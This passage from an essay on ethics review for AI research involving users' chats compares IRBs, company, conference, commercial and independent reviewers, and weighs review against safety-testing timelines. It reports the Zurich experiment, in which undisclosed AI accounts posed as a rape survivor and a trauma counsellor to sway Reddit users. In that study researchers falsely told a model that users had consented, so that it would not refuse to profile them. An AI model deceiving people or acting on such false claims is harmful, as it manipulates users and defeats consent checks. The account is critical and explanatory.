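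A committee at the University of Zurich did examine one project. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts did not disclose that they were AI, and some claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a model guessed the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. In their instructions to this model, the researchers falsely said that the users had consented and donated their data, presumably so that it wouldn't refuse.

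The faculty's ethics committee had advised the researchers in 2024 to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the forum's moderators, who learned about the experiment only afterwards, the researchers later changed their plan without going back to the committee. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

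A board under the Common Rule has more power than the Zurich committee did. Researchers must get its approval before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate danger, and it can suspend work that breaks its conditions. But it still depends largely on researchers to report their work. A benchmark team could get approval for a private test and then publish the items without telling the board, which might not find out until somebody complained.

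### Who else could refuse a project?

When no ethics board is involved, other reviewers may do part of its job. They differ mainly in what they can stop and whom they answer to.

| Reviewer | What it can refuse | When | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company privacy or legal team** | A project or data release, unless managers overrule it | Usually before the work | The company |
| **Conference ethics reviewers** | They can advise against publication; the organisers decide | After most of the work | The conference |
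| **Commercial ethics board** | Its approval | Before the work | The client that pays it, and regulators where the law requires review |
| **Independent panel** | Whatever its founding rules allow | Depends on those rules | Ideally the public, but often the company that appointed it |

A company's own reviewers know its systems and can act quickly. Ai2's legal team, for example, reviewed each release of *WildChat* for compliance with data protection law and ethical standards. But lawyers tend to ask whether a project is lawful and how it might harm their employer, and Nadia could still hate a lawful test. Some companies go further. Microsoft's research division, for instance, has run its own IRB. But users have no say in who sits on such a board and usually can't read its decisions.

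Conference reviewers are independent of the company, but they see the research only after it is done. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks researchers whether their paper describes the risks to participants, whether they disclosed those risks, and whether they obtained IRB approval or an equivalent. Researchers can answer that the question does not apply. They must also leave their institution's name out of the initial submission to keep it anonymous, so reviewers can't check an approval at that stage.

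Asking about ethics review works better for people whom researchers recruit than for people who appear in their data. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from chatbots, reports a departmental committee's approval for its study with outside raters. *DeEscalWild* (2026), a benchmark for de-escalation training made from social media videos, says the work was not human subjects research and also compares it to exempt research. It stresses that the videos' creators shared them voluntarily, but that doesn't show what the other people in them wanted. A conference could ask specifically about people whose words, images or private lives appear in a dataset. However, rejecting a paper would not retrieve a dataset that had already been released, and a company that never submits a paper would never be asked.

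Commercial boards already review many drug trials, and an AI company could hire one, but it might choose a board that rarely rejects studies. In 2009, American government investigators sent a fictitious surgical study to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and one approved it.

An independent panel could include privacy experts, chatbot users and someone to represent people like Leila, but it would need secure funding and some power. In April 2019, Google dissolved an outside AI ethics council little more than a week after announcing it, because of protests over its membership. To be more than an adviser, a panel would need the right to see test plans before staff draw a sample and the right to publish its refusals. The company could still ignore a refusal, but the public would know about it.

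### Would review delay safety work?

Full review often takes weeks, while a company may have only days between finishing a model and releasing it. If a board delays a replay, the company might release the model without that test, and users could encounter failures that the test would have caught. Most replays also expose each user to very little risk, so requiring a meeting for each one would take time that reviewers should spend on dangerous projects.

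This is a good argument against reviewing every test separately, but a weaker one against reviewing the method. A board could approve a standing plan that sets out which chats a company may sample, who may read them, and when it must delete them. Staff could then run the same test on each new model and return to the board only if they wanted to change the plan, perhaps to keep difficult chats permanently or publish some of them. OpenAI filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release, so a company can plan at least some of these studies in advance.

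The research on delusions also suggests that review need not be very slow. Moore and colleagues began collecting logs in September 2025 and published their analysis in March 2026, and the *DelusionEval* benchmark appeared that August. They do not report how long their board took, and a university study has more time than a product launch. But the subject was urgent, the data were about as sensitive as chats can be, and they still had a usable benchmark within a year.

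An emergency may justify examining conversations before a review. If a newly released model starts encouraging users to harm themselves, staff should be able to examine the relevant conversations that day and explain their decision to a reviewer later. A routine test before a planned release is not an emergency, because the company knows its launch date and has time to request a review first.
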